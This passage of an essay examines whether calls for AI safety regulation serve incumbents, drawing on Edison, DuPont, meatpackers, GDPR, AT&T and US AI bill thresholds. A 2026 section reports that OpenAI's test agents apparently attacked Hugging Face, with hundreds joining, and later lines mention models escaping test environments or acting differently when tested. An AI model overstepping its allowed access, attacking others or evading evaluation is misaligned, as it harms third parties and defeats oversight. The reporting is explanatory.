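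As a remedy, Brown proposed a legal limit of 300 volts. He told his readers that the companies would need only some extra wire, about twice as much as they already had. A company operating at 1,000 volts would actually have needed about 11 times as much copper to deliver the same power over the same distance with the same loss. For a given amount of power, current rises as voltage falls, and the heat lost in a wire rises with the square of the current, so cutting 1,000 volts to 300 multiplies the current by 3.3 and the loss by about 11. The limit would have removed the main advantage of alternating current. Edison's network never exceeded 220 volts, so it would have complied without any changes.

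Edison's company also helped Brown find allies. Its secretary and treasurer, Frank Hastings, sent him a list of Missouri officials and suggested sending each a pamphlet. In March 1889 Brown asked Edison for a testimonial to show the mayor of Scranton, Pennsylvania, where he was promoting the 300-volt limit, and Edison sent one. Ten days later Brown asked him to approve $5,000 for a scheme to use Westinghouse machines for executions and for a public test of their efficiency. He said it would help him shut down overhead alternating circuits through the Board of Health and would "head off investors". Somebody stole these letters from Brown's office, and the *New York Sun* published them that August.

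The campaign continued after the exposure because a public death gave it a better opportunity. On 11 October 1889 a lineman named John Feeks died in the wires above a Manhattan street, and his body burned there for most of an hour in front of thousands of people. Three days later Lloyd Bryce of the *North American Review* telegraphed Edison to ask for an article, warning that by a later issue the public "will probably have forgotten much about the circumstances". Reporters who had read about Brown's secret backing two months earlier now followed him around the city as he measured leaking current.

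In *The Dangers of Electric Lighting*, Edison (1889) argued that burying the wires would only move the deaths into manholes and houses, because no insulation lasted. He wanted inspectors to limit voltages as they already limited the pressure in steam boilers. He would allow direct current at up to 600 or 700 volts, but he could not name a safe level for alternating current and would have liked to prohibit it. He denied that this was an argument for monopoly. He wrote that his company had bought the patents for an alternating system, but that he had opposed the purchase and kept the system off the market.

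Edison could have sold the technology he was attacking, which is evidence that he was sincere. He also predicted in a private letter of November 1886 that Westinghouse would kill a customer within six months, so he seems to have believed in the danger before it became useful to him. His commercial interest shows more clearly in the remedy he chose and in his company's secrecy in promoting it.

The campaign failed for several reasons. Bills to limit voltage came close to passing in Ohio and Virginia, but Westinghouse had the money and lawyers to fight back. The overhead wires frightened New Yorkers, who wanted them buried. Edison opposed burying them, and the city had the dangerous lines cut down that winter. Meanwhile, engineers were making alternating current safer. Physics World adds that alternating current could also run motors and cross long distances, which mattered more as customers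 wanted electricity for more than lighting. Edison's colleagues could see these advantages. He lost control of his company in a merger in 1889, and within two years it was developing alternating-current equipment.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

When the economist Bruce Yandle reviewed regulations for the federal government, he found that some companies wanted the costly rules he had expected them to oppose. His 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists* explained why, using laws against Sunday alcohol sales as an example. Baptists supported the laws for moral reasons, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained a day without legal competitors. The two groups never had to meet, and politicians could help the bootleggers while publicly agreeing with the Baptists.

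Yandle claims that regulation lasts when it has both kinds of supporter. Edison had a moral cause, but no large group backed his particular rule on moral grounds, because the angry public that could have played the Baptists' part demanded buried wires instead. The theory therefore requires the sincere group and the greedy one to want the same law, not just to worry about the same thing.

In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Yandle applies his "bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI. He suggests that Sam Altman, who asked Congress for a licensing agency in 2023, may be both the Baptist, who makes the moral case for regulation, and the bootlegger, who profits from it. Yandle doesn't claim to know whether Altman's moral appeal was sincere. He worries that when companies and officials examine new products together, each company can learn what its competitors are developing while the government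 watches.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours private governance of AI, casts safety advocates as the Baptists in a "bootleggers and Baptists" coalition and accepts that many are sincere. It argues that the leading developers also have a motive to support regulation, because competition has cut the price of a given quality of AI model by about 80% since 2023 and costly rules could slow new entrants. But it goes too far in saying that such a coalition produces the same result as direct industry lobbying, since sincere advocates can insist on terms that companies dislike.

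### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were gases used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would break up high in the atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. DuPont disputed the science and lobbied against regulation, though it promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978. When further rules looked unlikely, DuPont cut back its research on substitutes.

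In 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica each spring. In September 1986 DuPont said it supported international limits on CFCs, and a year later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the chemicals by the end of the century. Early in March 1988 DuPont's chief executive told three senators that the evidence still didn't justify ending production. Within three weeks, after an international scientific panel had found ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well, the company announced that it would phase out production.

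Historians disagree about why DuPont changed its position in 1986. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), emphasise profit. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin margins. Substitutes would sell for more, and although they were hard to develop, DuPont was well placed to do so. But customers wouldn't pay the higher price until a rule took CFCs off the market. An international rule would also bind DuPont's European competitors.

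Some European officials suspected that American producers secretly had substitutes ready. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, rejected this in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991). Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives more weight to scientific assessment and the threat of regulation. DuPont had reason to fear that the United States would act alone and leave foreign producers free to sell, so even without a secret substitute, a global limit was the better of two bad outcomes for the company. DuPont's reversal in March 1988 closely followed new evidence, which fits an explanation based on science, but the same evidence also made refusing to change course more dangerous for the company's reputation.

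The remedy worked whichever account is right. A 2022 United Nations assessment projected that ozone over most of the world would recover to its 1980 level by about 2040. Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those too. DuPont had much less control than Edison over how the problem was defined. Independent scientists identified the cause against its wishes, and the limits applied to DuPont's own products.

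### Summer and autumn 2026

Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July 2026. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the technical report it published that August. An investigation published the same month by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. These reports could support either of two explanations, that the models had become too capable and too willing to break rules or that OpenAI had built a bad test. The Associated Press describes the year's incidents partly as failures by companies to design safe experiments.

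Both causes are plausible, and they call for different remedies. A company that ran a careless experiment should improve its containment and perhaps pay for the damage. If frontier models are becoming dangerous in general, the whole industry may need outside evaluators and a slower pace. The second explanation spreads the responsibility and advertises how capable the models are. It may still be right, because a test environment that could hold last year's model may fail to hold this year's.

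On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public post that called for a pause in development to keep "superhuman" systems from escaping their makers' control. OpenAI published its essay the next day, with a title that borrowed Kingdon's metaphor of a "policy window", and Amodei's first essay followed three days later. Kingdon would expect such quick replies, which can look opportunistic, from anyone with a proposal already in hand. OpenAI had asked California for tougher rules in August, and Anthropic told the Associated Press that it had been calling for regulation for several years.

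The companies took up Coxon's alarm, but they asked for rules under which development could continue, whereas he wanted it to stop. There had been a similar disagreement over what to do in New York in 1889, among people who agreed about the danger.

Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Harrison Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst, thinks their calls for caution were meant to please investors before the offerings and to prepare for a political shift at the midterm elections. But warnings can also frighten investors, particularly when the companies have paused or delayed training. American securities law requires companies selling shares to disclose material risks, so they would have had to make some of the gloomier statements whatever their executives believed. The offerings gave the companies a motive to look careful, but do little to show whether their concern was sincere.

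There was an opportunity for regulation in some places but not others. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create a cabinet-level agency, and Democratic governors hurried to show concern. Trump's opposition meant that political conditions never favoured federal regulation.

### The donors behind the warnings

Some critics think the alarm was organised. In Townhall, Erick Erickson writes that the first three accounts to amplify Coxon's post belonged to people running groups that received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. That fund directs the giving of Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic. Erickson adds that Coxon once held a scholarship from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, who he says led Anthropic's first large funding round. He discloses that Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote nearly all of the column and concluded that the events looked like a campaign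 for regulatory capture.

Public records confirm part of this account and contradict another part. Anthropic announced in May 2021 that Tallinn had led that round and Moskovitz had taken part. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes its grants and names Tallinn as its main funder. So people who invested in Anthropic also fund AI safety work, including groups that campaign for regulation. Good Ventures' support for AI safety is public too, but confirming the scholarship would require a matching grant record, and a scholarship in 2022 would be weak evidence about a resignation four years later.

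None of these records shows that a donor or Anthropic directed the response to Coxon. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads an advocacy group, did tell Associated Press that he had counselled Coxon before the resignation. But he also accuses the AI companies of diverting the political will to act, so he seems unlikely to be acting for one of them. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* notes that Tallinn co-founded leading centres for the study of AI safety. The earliest of them predates Anthropic by nearly a decade, so his concern about safety could explain his investment. He still has a financial interest to declare when groups he funds propose rules that would favour Anthropic, though a pause of the kind Coxon wanted would probably reduce the value of his shares.

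### Whether catastrophe distracts from present harms

Another objection is that the warnings, even if sincere, draw attention away from present problems. James O'Sullivan argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an article in the magazine *Noema*, that the prospect of superintelligence turns questions about corporate accountability, lost jobs and biased algorithms into abstract puzzles about controlling a future mind. The companies then appear to be humanity's reluctant guardians, although they are building what they warn about. A company safety team that writes about preventing extinction can make routine regulation look trivial. He also argues that universities and young researchers follow funding towards future risks, and that people already subject to algorithmic surveillance or automated weapons get less attention.

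Sarah Shoker makes a narrower, more practical version of the charge. She thinks the industry is more comfortable discussing future threats than arguing about surveillance or the environmental impact of data centres. The Wire Science suggests this is because warning about a hypothetical danger demands less sacrifice from a company than repairing harm its products already do.

O'Sullivan's best evidence concerns governments. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned civil rights and labour, but placed its strongest duties on developers of very large models. Britain set up a taskforce to study extreme risks. These examples show what governments chose to emphasise, but not what they would have done otherwise. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes the same point, arguing that the release of ChatGPT could have increased both investment in AI and fear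 of it, without the fear drawing attention away from anything. The paper accepts, however, that executives who promote self-regulation could distract from present harms.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of the charge in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants were assigned to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Participants then judged which outcomes AI could cause, how likely each was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

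Reading about existential risk strengthened people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both the first and third experiments. It did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Every group in the third experiment considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophes, and considered immediate harms more likely.

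In the second experiment, however, the existential headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of tests, this drop was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051), and the third and largest experiment showed no such drop. The result may have been due to chance, and it gives little support to a general distraction effect.

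The experiments are good evidence that a frightening headline doesn't make ordinary readers stop caring about present harms, but they are much weaker evidence about legislators. A participant can rate two dangers highly without having to choose between them, but a committee that spends a month on runaway AI can't spend that month on surveillance. Participants also read a few headlines once, whereas officials may hear from the same lobbyists for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions.

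Extinction may also not be a useful subject for anyone trying to command public attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and campaign organisations, found that campaigns about existential risk had not mobilised people for long, and that people were more concerned about jobs, relationships and mental health. Extinction would therefore have been a poor subject for a company trying to distract the public in 2025. It may have been more effective in 2026, after Coxon's post, which Townhall says drew 165 million views.

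To test whether warnings of catastrophe divert legislators from present harms, researchers would need to compare the hearings, staff time and agency budgets devoted to each, before and after a surge of warnings. Britain's taskforce would be a good first case, because without the fear of catastrophe its money might have gone to regulators dealing with current uses of AI, or might never have been allocated.

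## How safety rules can protect established firms

When a legislature acts on a warning, companies must spend money to comply, and some can afford it more easily than others. Sacks's complaint about costs that big laboratories can absorb repeats an argument economists have refined for more than fifty years. They have described when a company gains from a rule it must also obey, so the complaint can be checked.

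### Why an industry might want regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler proposed that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. The state has the power to compel, which even the most powerful citizen lacks. An industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out newcomers, weaken substitute products or fix prices.

Established firms may prefer control of entry to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms, which then share it. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. In interstate trucking, the number of licensed carriers fell from about 25,600 in 1940 to 15,900 in 1959, even though the amount of freight they carried grew immensely.

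Voters together lose more from rules that protect established firms than the industry gains, but the firms can still win, even though they are the smaller group, because each voter loses too little to bother finding out and objecting. Each firm gains enough to pay for a campaign, and politicians need the money and votes that firms can bring.

Stigler's best example for safety rules is the weight limit on trucks. By the early 1930s every American state had one, and preventing damage to roads was a good public reason for it. But Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served one railway station and only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more. The number of stations a truck served made no difference to the damage it did to roads, but only trucks serving two or more competed with the railways. Across the country, limits were looser where farmers owned many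 trucks, where railway hauls were long and trucks therefore threatened the railways less, and where roads were better. Those three factors explained about half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks. Since road quality was one of them, concern for the roads seems to have influenced the limits along with private interests.

His other evidence is weaker. When he tested whether larger and more urban occupations obtained licensing laws earlier, more than half of his estimates weren't statistically significant. He claimed only "a modicum" of support from another comparison between occupations. According to ProMarket, much American regulation of entry and prices, including in trucking and airlines, disappeared in the 1970s and early 1980s. Industries that controlled their regulators should have been able to prevent that.

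Stigler also did not think that regulation always favours the largest firms. When the government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received only 3.8%. Small firms have votes and sympathetic legislators, so they often do better in politics than in the market.

### Raising rivals' costs

A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman compared this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its rivals give up. Raising rivals' costs does not require the firm to sell at a loss, and it is profitable even if the rivals survive, because they have to sell less or charge more. A compulsory product standard might exclude rivals at almost no cost to a firm that already meets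 it.

Their model has one dominant firm and many small competitors. Suppose a rule raises the small firms' marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. They cut their output, and the dominant firm can then charge more for the quantity it already sells. It gains if that price increase is larger than the increase in its own average cost. The price increase is

rise in rivals' marginal cost ÷ (1 + *e* / ((1 − *s*) × *k*))

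where *e* measures how strongly buyers respond to price, *s* is the dominant firm's market share, and *k* measures how strongly the rivals' output responds to price. If *s* is one half, *e* is 1 and *k* is 2, the divisor is 2. A rule that adds $10 to the rivals' costs then lets the dominant firm charge $5 more, and it gains if its own average cost rises by less than $5. If buyers can easily switch to something else, *e* is large and the gain is small.

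A year later, in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984) used the idea to test the motives behind a rule. If the rule couldn't plausibly raise rivals' costs and bring in extra profit, one can reject the theory that firms in the industry obtained it for that purpose. Passing the test is much weaker evidence of motive, because the same rule can correct a real problem and enrich some producers. They also admitted that there was little decisive evidence that profit-seeking alone explained safety and environmental laws.

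### A worked example

Most early theory on how firms raise their rivals' costs concerned costs that rise with output, as Hviid and Olczak observe in *Raising rivals fixed costs*. Many AI safety duties are closer to fixed costs, since a company writes one safety plan whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. A fixed cost can stop a company from entering the market, though it doesn't make companies that stay in the market produce less.

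Suppose two companies sell the same AI service and a third is considering entering the market. Each company decides how much to sell. The price is *a* minus the total quantity sold, and *a* is 12 more than the cost of a unit. Each company does best by selling half of the difference between 12 and the others' total sales. With two companies, each sells 4 units at a margin of 4 and earns 16 (in millions of dollars). With three, each sells 3 units at a margin of 3 and earns 9.

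Entry costs 5, so without a safety rule the third company would enter and make a profit of 4. If a rule costs every company *F*, the newcomer stays out once *F* exceeds 4. The incumbents then earn 16 − *F* each, which is more than the 9 they would earn without the rule as long as *F* is below 7.

| Cost of the rule, *F* | Does the third company enter? | Profit of each incumbent | Change from no rule | Consumer surplus |
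|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 9 | 0 | 40.5 |
| 3 | Yes | 6 | −3 | 40.5 |
| 5 | No | 11 | +2 | 32 |
| 6 | No | 10 | +1 | 32 |
| 8 | No | 8 | −1 | 32 |

Incumbents should therefore support rules that cost between 4 and 7 and oppose rules that cost less or more. A company may oppose one safety bill and support another for this reason, without having changed its view of the danger.

Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. In this market it is half the square of the quantity sold, so it falls from 40.5 to 32 when the third company stays out. With *F* at 5, the incumbents gain 4 between them and the newcomer forgoes 4. These amounts cancel, so the net cost to society is the buyers' loss of 8.5. The rule is worth having if it prevents accidents that would have cost more than that, even though the incumbents profit from it.

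Salop and colleagues also imagined companies bidding for and against a rule. The newcomer would pay up to 4 to stop this rule. The incumbents together would pay up to 14 − 2*F*, so they would outbid the newcomer only if *F* were below 5. The incumbents' largest possible gain is just under 6, so buyers, who stand to lose 8.5, could always outbid them. But if ten million customers share that loss, each loses 85 cents and has no reason to bid, which is Stigler's point. The newcomer may not bid either, because it may not exist yet and so would have no lobbyist.

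If the newcomer is exempt, it enters, and the incumbents earn 9 − *F*, which is less than they would earn without the rule, whatever the rule costs. A partial exemption can also remove the incumbents' gain. If the newcomer pays a fraction of *F*, the rule keeps it out only when its payment exceeds 4, and the incumbents gain only when *F* is below 7. Both conditions can hold only if the newcomer pays more than four-sevenths of what the incumbents pay, so halving the newcomer's cost would be enough.

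The example assumes that the rule doesn't make buyers want the product more. If a rule costing 3 reassured them enough to raise the 12 to 14, each of three companies would earn 12.25 before compliance costs and 9.25 after them. The incumbents would gain slightly and the newcomer would still enter. Meat inspection in the United States involved both the wish to reassure buyers and the wish to burden competitors.

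### What the meatpackers wanted

In the 1880s a few Chicago companies, chiefly Armour, Swift and Morris, began slaughtering cattle centrally and sending the beef east in refrigerated railway cars. The beef was cheaper than local meat, and butchers in the eastern cities replied that it was unsafe. In *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection*, Gary Libecap (1991) connects the Meat Inspection Act of 1891 to the fears of these local slaughterhouses and of the farmers who sold their livestock to the packers. The established firms in this case were mostly small businesses that wanted to restrain large newcomers.

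Dairy farmers made similar accusations against margarine and gained more from them. *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Marc Law and Gary Libecap, 2006) describes a federal law of 1886 that taxed margarine at two cents a pound. The law also charged manufacturers $600 a year, wholesalers $480 and retailers $48. The retailers' fee was a fixed cost like *F*, because a shop that sold a few tubs paid as much as one that sold many.

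The Chicago packers also backed the 1891 Act, but their reason was that government inspection could reassure foreign buyers. Germany and other European countries had banned American pork, citing disease, and American meat exports fell from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million in 1882. Patrick Newman (2024) reports in *Playing the Defense* that the packers at first hesitated to ask for inspection because it might look like an admission that their meat was unsafe. After the Act, several countries lifted their bans, though Germany continued to protect its own producers. By 1900, exports had recovered to $114 million.

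The 1906 Act followed Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, which described filthy conditions in the Chicago plants. In *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963), the historian Gabriel Kolko argued that the large packers welcomed regulation, especially when it fell on their many small competitors, and rejected the usual story that reformers defeated the packers. In Libecap's account of 1891, the packers' rivals campaigned against them. Much of the apparent conflict between the two accounts comes from their covering different laws.

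Newman shares Kolko's suspicion of the 1906 Act but corrects him on what the packers did. They fought the first bill, which would have made them pay for inspection and let officials set sanitary standards. Thomas Wilson of Morris & Company told a House committee that the government could send as many inspectors as it liked, "provided we do not have to pay for them". He also complained that smaller firms escaped both the expense of inspection and the loss of condemned animals. After Congress made taxpayers fund inspection instead, Armour promised the law its hearty support. The packers got the terms of the Act changed to suit them, although they hadn't started the campaign for it.

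That year J. Ogden Armour, who ran the family firm, wrote that evading inspection would be commercially "suicidal", a remark quoted in the Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era*. No packer could sell across state lines or abroad without inspection, and he added that a large packer also had to refuse meat from small plants that inspectors hadn't approved. The passage contains both a motive to satisfy buyers and a motive to burden rivals, and Armour may have seen no difference between them.

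It is harder to show that inspection drove small firms out. Newman says the 1906 Act did so, and that the 1891 Act had already favoured large packers, whose inspected meat sold for slightly more. The number of slaughtering and packing firms fell from 1,367 in 1889 to 1,080 in 1899, but it might have fallen anyway, because a financial panic struck in 1893 and refrigeration had made large plants cheaper to run. Newman is also a fellow of the Mises Institute, which favours free markets, and he attributes selfish motives to the reformers on thin evidence. He sensibly says a historian must show both that a group lobbied for a rule in order to benefit and that it did benefit while the public lost, but he supports the first claim much better than the second.

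The danger from the meat is still disputed. Cafe Hayek's *If Only We Could Be Protected From the Disease of Rent-Seeking* (2016) calls it a "myth" and quotes Libecap, who found no evidence of a major health problem from domestic beef. His finding doesn't cover pork, and Newman concedes that the packers sold pork infected with the parasite that causes trichinosis, though thorough cooking reduced the risk. Law and Libecap mention research on a growing threat from tuberculosis in cattle.

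They also studied the Pure Food and Drugs Act, which Congress passed in the same year. Producers of older goods had hoped it would restrain newer goods, and officials and women's groups wanted it for other reasons. These supporters failed to control the agency that enforced the law or the legal conditions in which it worked, and they didn't benefit as they had expected.

### Privacy rules and small suppliers

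Better data exist for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a European law that took effect in May 2018 and restricts how organisations of nearly every size handle personal data. Dickinson expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them. Neither company proposed the GDPR, but it seems to have helped both for a time.

In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. In the week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began, websites' use of vendors for European visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, so the relative concentration of the vendor market rose by 17%, mainly because Google and Facebook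 gained share. A website shares responsibility for what its vendors do with visitors' data, which may be why websites preferred large vendors they thought regulators would accept.

By the end of 2018, however, both overall changes had disappeared. The effect lasted only among advertising vendors, whom regulators were watching most closely. The study is good evidence that a rule can help large firms without any lobbying by them. It also gives a reason not to judge a rule by its first few months.

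Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues found larger losses among apps in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). Using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019, they estimated that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave and that the entry of new ones fell by half in the following quarters. Nobody knows in advance which apps will succeed, so some that never appeared would have become popular. In the researchers' model of the market, users lost about a third of consumer surplus in the long run.

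That figure corresponds to the 8.5 in the worked example. It leaves out whatever people gained from better privacy, so it can't show that the law did more harm than good. Google also changes its own rules for the store, and the GDPR covered any app with European users, so the researchers had no clean comparison group of unaffected apps. Still, the fall in entry is large enough to take seriously, and it is what the theory predicts for a costly rule that doesn't exempt small firms.

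### Whether AI safety is especially open to capture

Thomas Metcalf argued in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) that efforts to regulate AI for safety are especially open to capture. The R Street Institute gives two reasons for a similar view. First, many people fear AI, and a frightened public may accept a costly rule without asking who wrote it. In a poll the institute cites, 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high, while only 25% rated its benefits that way. Second, developers know far more about their models than legislators do, so they can influence details that outsiders barely notice, such as the legal definition of a developer, which may determine who bears the costs.

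Callander adds that newcomers may copy the leaders' technical approach because they fear the leaders would otherwise lobby for standards against them. A company with a different and safer kind of AI might then have to pass tests that officials wrote for language models.

These are reasons to expect attempts at capture, but they don't show that the attempts succeed. Medicines and aircraft also frighten people and are hard for legislators to understand, and rules for both have saved many lives. R Street itself reports that leadership in AI has alternated among five or six companies, with another ten close behind. Competition that close suggests no rule had yet given the leaders much protection.

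### Where the thresholds fall

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 all use thresholds to limit which developers they cover. SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with less than $500 million in revenue, including that of affiliated companies, are exempt from the heaviest duties but must still publish some information about their models and report serious incidents.

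New York's legislature wrote the RAISE Act to cover developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that adopted California's revenue threshold of $500 million. The law takes effect in January 2027.

Compliance costs look small for a company above that line. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that setting up a quality-management system for high-risk AI would cost a company €193,000 to €330,000. Frontier developers also need specialists who can test for dangerous capabilities. If a developer spent $10 million a year on compliance, enough to pay 20 people $500,000 each, that would be 2% of the revenue at which the full duties begin.

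Compared with training budgets, the same sum looks modest now but may not stay so. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) cites a projection that the cost of training a model with 10²⁶ operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. Compliance at $10 million would rise from 6% of the training bill to 32%. Costs may be falling even faster, since Anthropic reportedly trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet with slightly less computing power for a few tens of millions of dollars. As training gets cheaper, smaller companies will cross the computing threshold, and the revenue threshold will have to do more of the work of sparing them. (In SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, a model also had to cost more than $100 million, so cheaper training would have taken models out of the law instead.)

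For now, a start-up below SB 53's revenue threshold is in the same position as the exempt newcomer in the example, where the incumbents could only lose. The law is therefore a poor tool for keeping start-ups out of the market. OpenAI lobbied against it, as an incumbent in the example would.

Anthropic endorsed the law, perhaps because it was concerned about the danger. It may also have seen an advantage over some rivals, whose *F* was higher. Its own *F* was close to zero because it had had a published safety policy since 2023 and was already doing much of what the law required. Or it may have hoped, as the meatpackers did, that regulation would reassure customers. The thresholds don't show which of these explanations is right, but they make it unlikely that Anthropic was trying to block small start-ups.

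The criticism that safety rules protect established firms is stronger for a company approaching the revenue threshold. Suppose a company keeps 10% of its revenue as profit and would have to spend $10 million a year on compliance once its revenue passed $500 million. Growing from $500 million to $600 million would then add nothing to its profit, because compliance would use up the extra $10 million. The company might slow its growth or sell itself to a larger one that already has a compliance department. Investors may also anticipate these costs. In the worked example, a newcomer whose exemption ends when it succeeds will still be kept out if the later costs exceed 4 in today's money.

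Developers of open-weight models can publish a safety plan as easily as anyone else, so SB 53's main duties don't single them out. But no amount of spending would let them obey a rule to monitor every user or withdraw a released model. The revenue threshold doesn't exempt the biggest of them, such as Meta. Stigler would class such a rule with the dairy farmers' campaign against margarine, as an attack on a cheap substitute. In Salop and Scheffman's formula, a rule brings little gain while buyers can easily switch to something else, so a rule that restricted open models would be especially valuable to companies that sell access to closed ones. It could still be justified on safety grounds.

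Legislators can also lower a threshold later. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes to the legislature. Even if legislators never change the $500 million threshold, inflation will gradually extend the law to smaller companies.

Exempting newcomers gives incumbents a stronger reason to seek a rule that covers everyone. In the worked example with *F* at 5, incumbents earn 4 each when they have to comply and the newcomer is exempt. If the legislature then removes the exemption, the newcomer leaves (assuming it can recover its entry costs) and the incumbents earn 11 each. They gain 7 each, compared with 2 from a rule that covered everyone from the start, because they are already paying for compliance. Large developers that accepted a high threshold in 2025 may therefore campaign for a lower one a few years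 later. They may also have a better safety argument by then, since cheaper training will let small companies build models as capable as the ones that originally worried legislators.

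## Who controls the tests and the expertise

Legislators need evidence to judge whether small companies' models have become dangerous, and the AI companies hold most of it. These companies run the earliest tests and employ many of the people who can interpret the results, so they can influence what officials measure and see, whom officials treat as experts, and what score officials accept as a pass. A company can do this without lying. If it tests only whether its model would help a user build a weapon, and reports the results honestly, officials still don't learn whether the model would break out of its test environment.

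### AT&T and the telephone network

The American telephone company AT&T had this kind of control for decades. It ran most of the country's telephone network and made the telephones, which customers rented. Its tariff, the terms of service it filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), barred customers from attaching anything AT&T hadn't supplied. AT&T argued that one organisation had to be responsible for the whole network, because a fault in one place could spoil calls elsewhere.

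The Hush-A-Phone was a cup with no electrical parts that snapped onto a telephone's mouthpiece so that people nearby couldn't overhear. In 1955 the FCC accepted AT&T's complaint that the cup muffled speech, and dismissed the manufacturer's case. A federal appeals court reversed the decision in 1956. The judges noted that a caller could get the same effect by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, and held that customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

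AT&T interpreted the ruling narrowly and went on objecting to other devices, including the Carterfone, which Thomas Carter sold from 1959. It let an office connect a caller to someone on a two-way radio, such as a worker on an oil field. The user laid the telephone handset in a cradle, and sound passed between the two systems without a wire. AT&T told customers that the device broke the tariff, and Carter sued. The court referred the question to the FCC, which ruled in June 1968 that the Carterfone did no harm and that the ban was unlawful. The FCC also told the telephone companies they could propose technical standards to keep harmful equipment off the network.

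AT&T chose a more profitable safeguard. From January 1969, customers who wanted to connect outside equipment electrically had to rent a protective device that AT&T supplied and installed. AT&T didn't require the device for its own equipment. Customers who chose a competitor's product therefore had to pay an extra monthly charge and wait for AT&T's installer, a form of what Salop and Scheffman later called "raising rivals' costs."

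Part of the danger was real. A National Academy of Sciences panel examined it in a 1970 report, *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area*. Badly built equipment could put dangerous voltages on the line and injure telephone workers. Overly strong signals or poorly balanced circuits could leak noise into other people's calls. Faulty control signals could misdirect calls or disrupt billing. The panel agreed that AT&T's protective devices would prevent these harms, but thought that published standards with enforced certification could too.

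The FCC eventually chose standards, and in 1975 it adopted the rules known as Part 68. A manufacturer tested its product against published electrical limits, sent the results to the FCC and received a registration number. The customer could then plug the product into a standard jack with no AT&T device in between. The FCC extended the rules to ordinary telephones and office switchboards in 1976, and AT&T had to register its own new equipment as well.

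The FCC also defined harm as electrical danger to telephone workers, damage to the company's equipment, faults in billing equipment, and worse service for people who weren't on the call. AT&T had complained that the Hush-A-Phone muffled speech between the two people on the call, but that no longer counted as harm. AT&T's engineers still contributed, since nobody knew the network better, but they no longer decided which products passed. Answering machines, fax machines and modems then spread through American homes and offices without the damage AT&T had forecast.

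An AI regulator can't simply copy Part 68. Engineers could measure the voltage that would injure a line worker, and a telephone behaved the same in a laboratory as in a kitchen. Nobody has an equally good measure of how likely an AI model is to escape its developer's control, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. But AT&T's expertise was most valuable before anyone had written the standards, and AI companies are at that stage now.

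### How influence reaches officials

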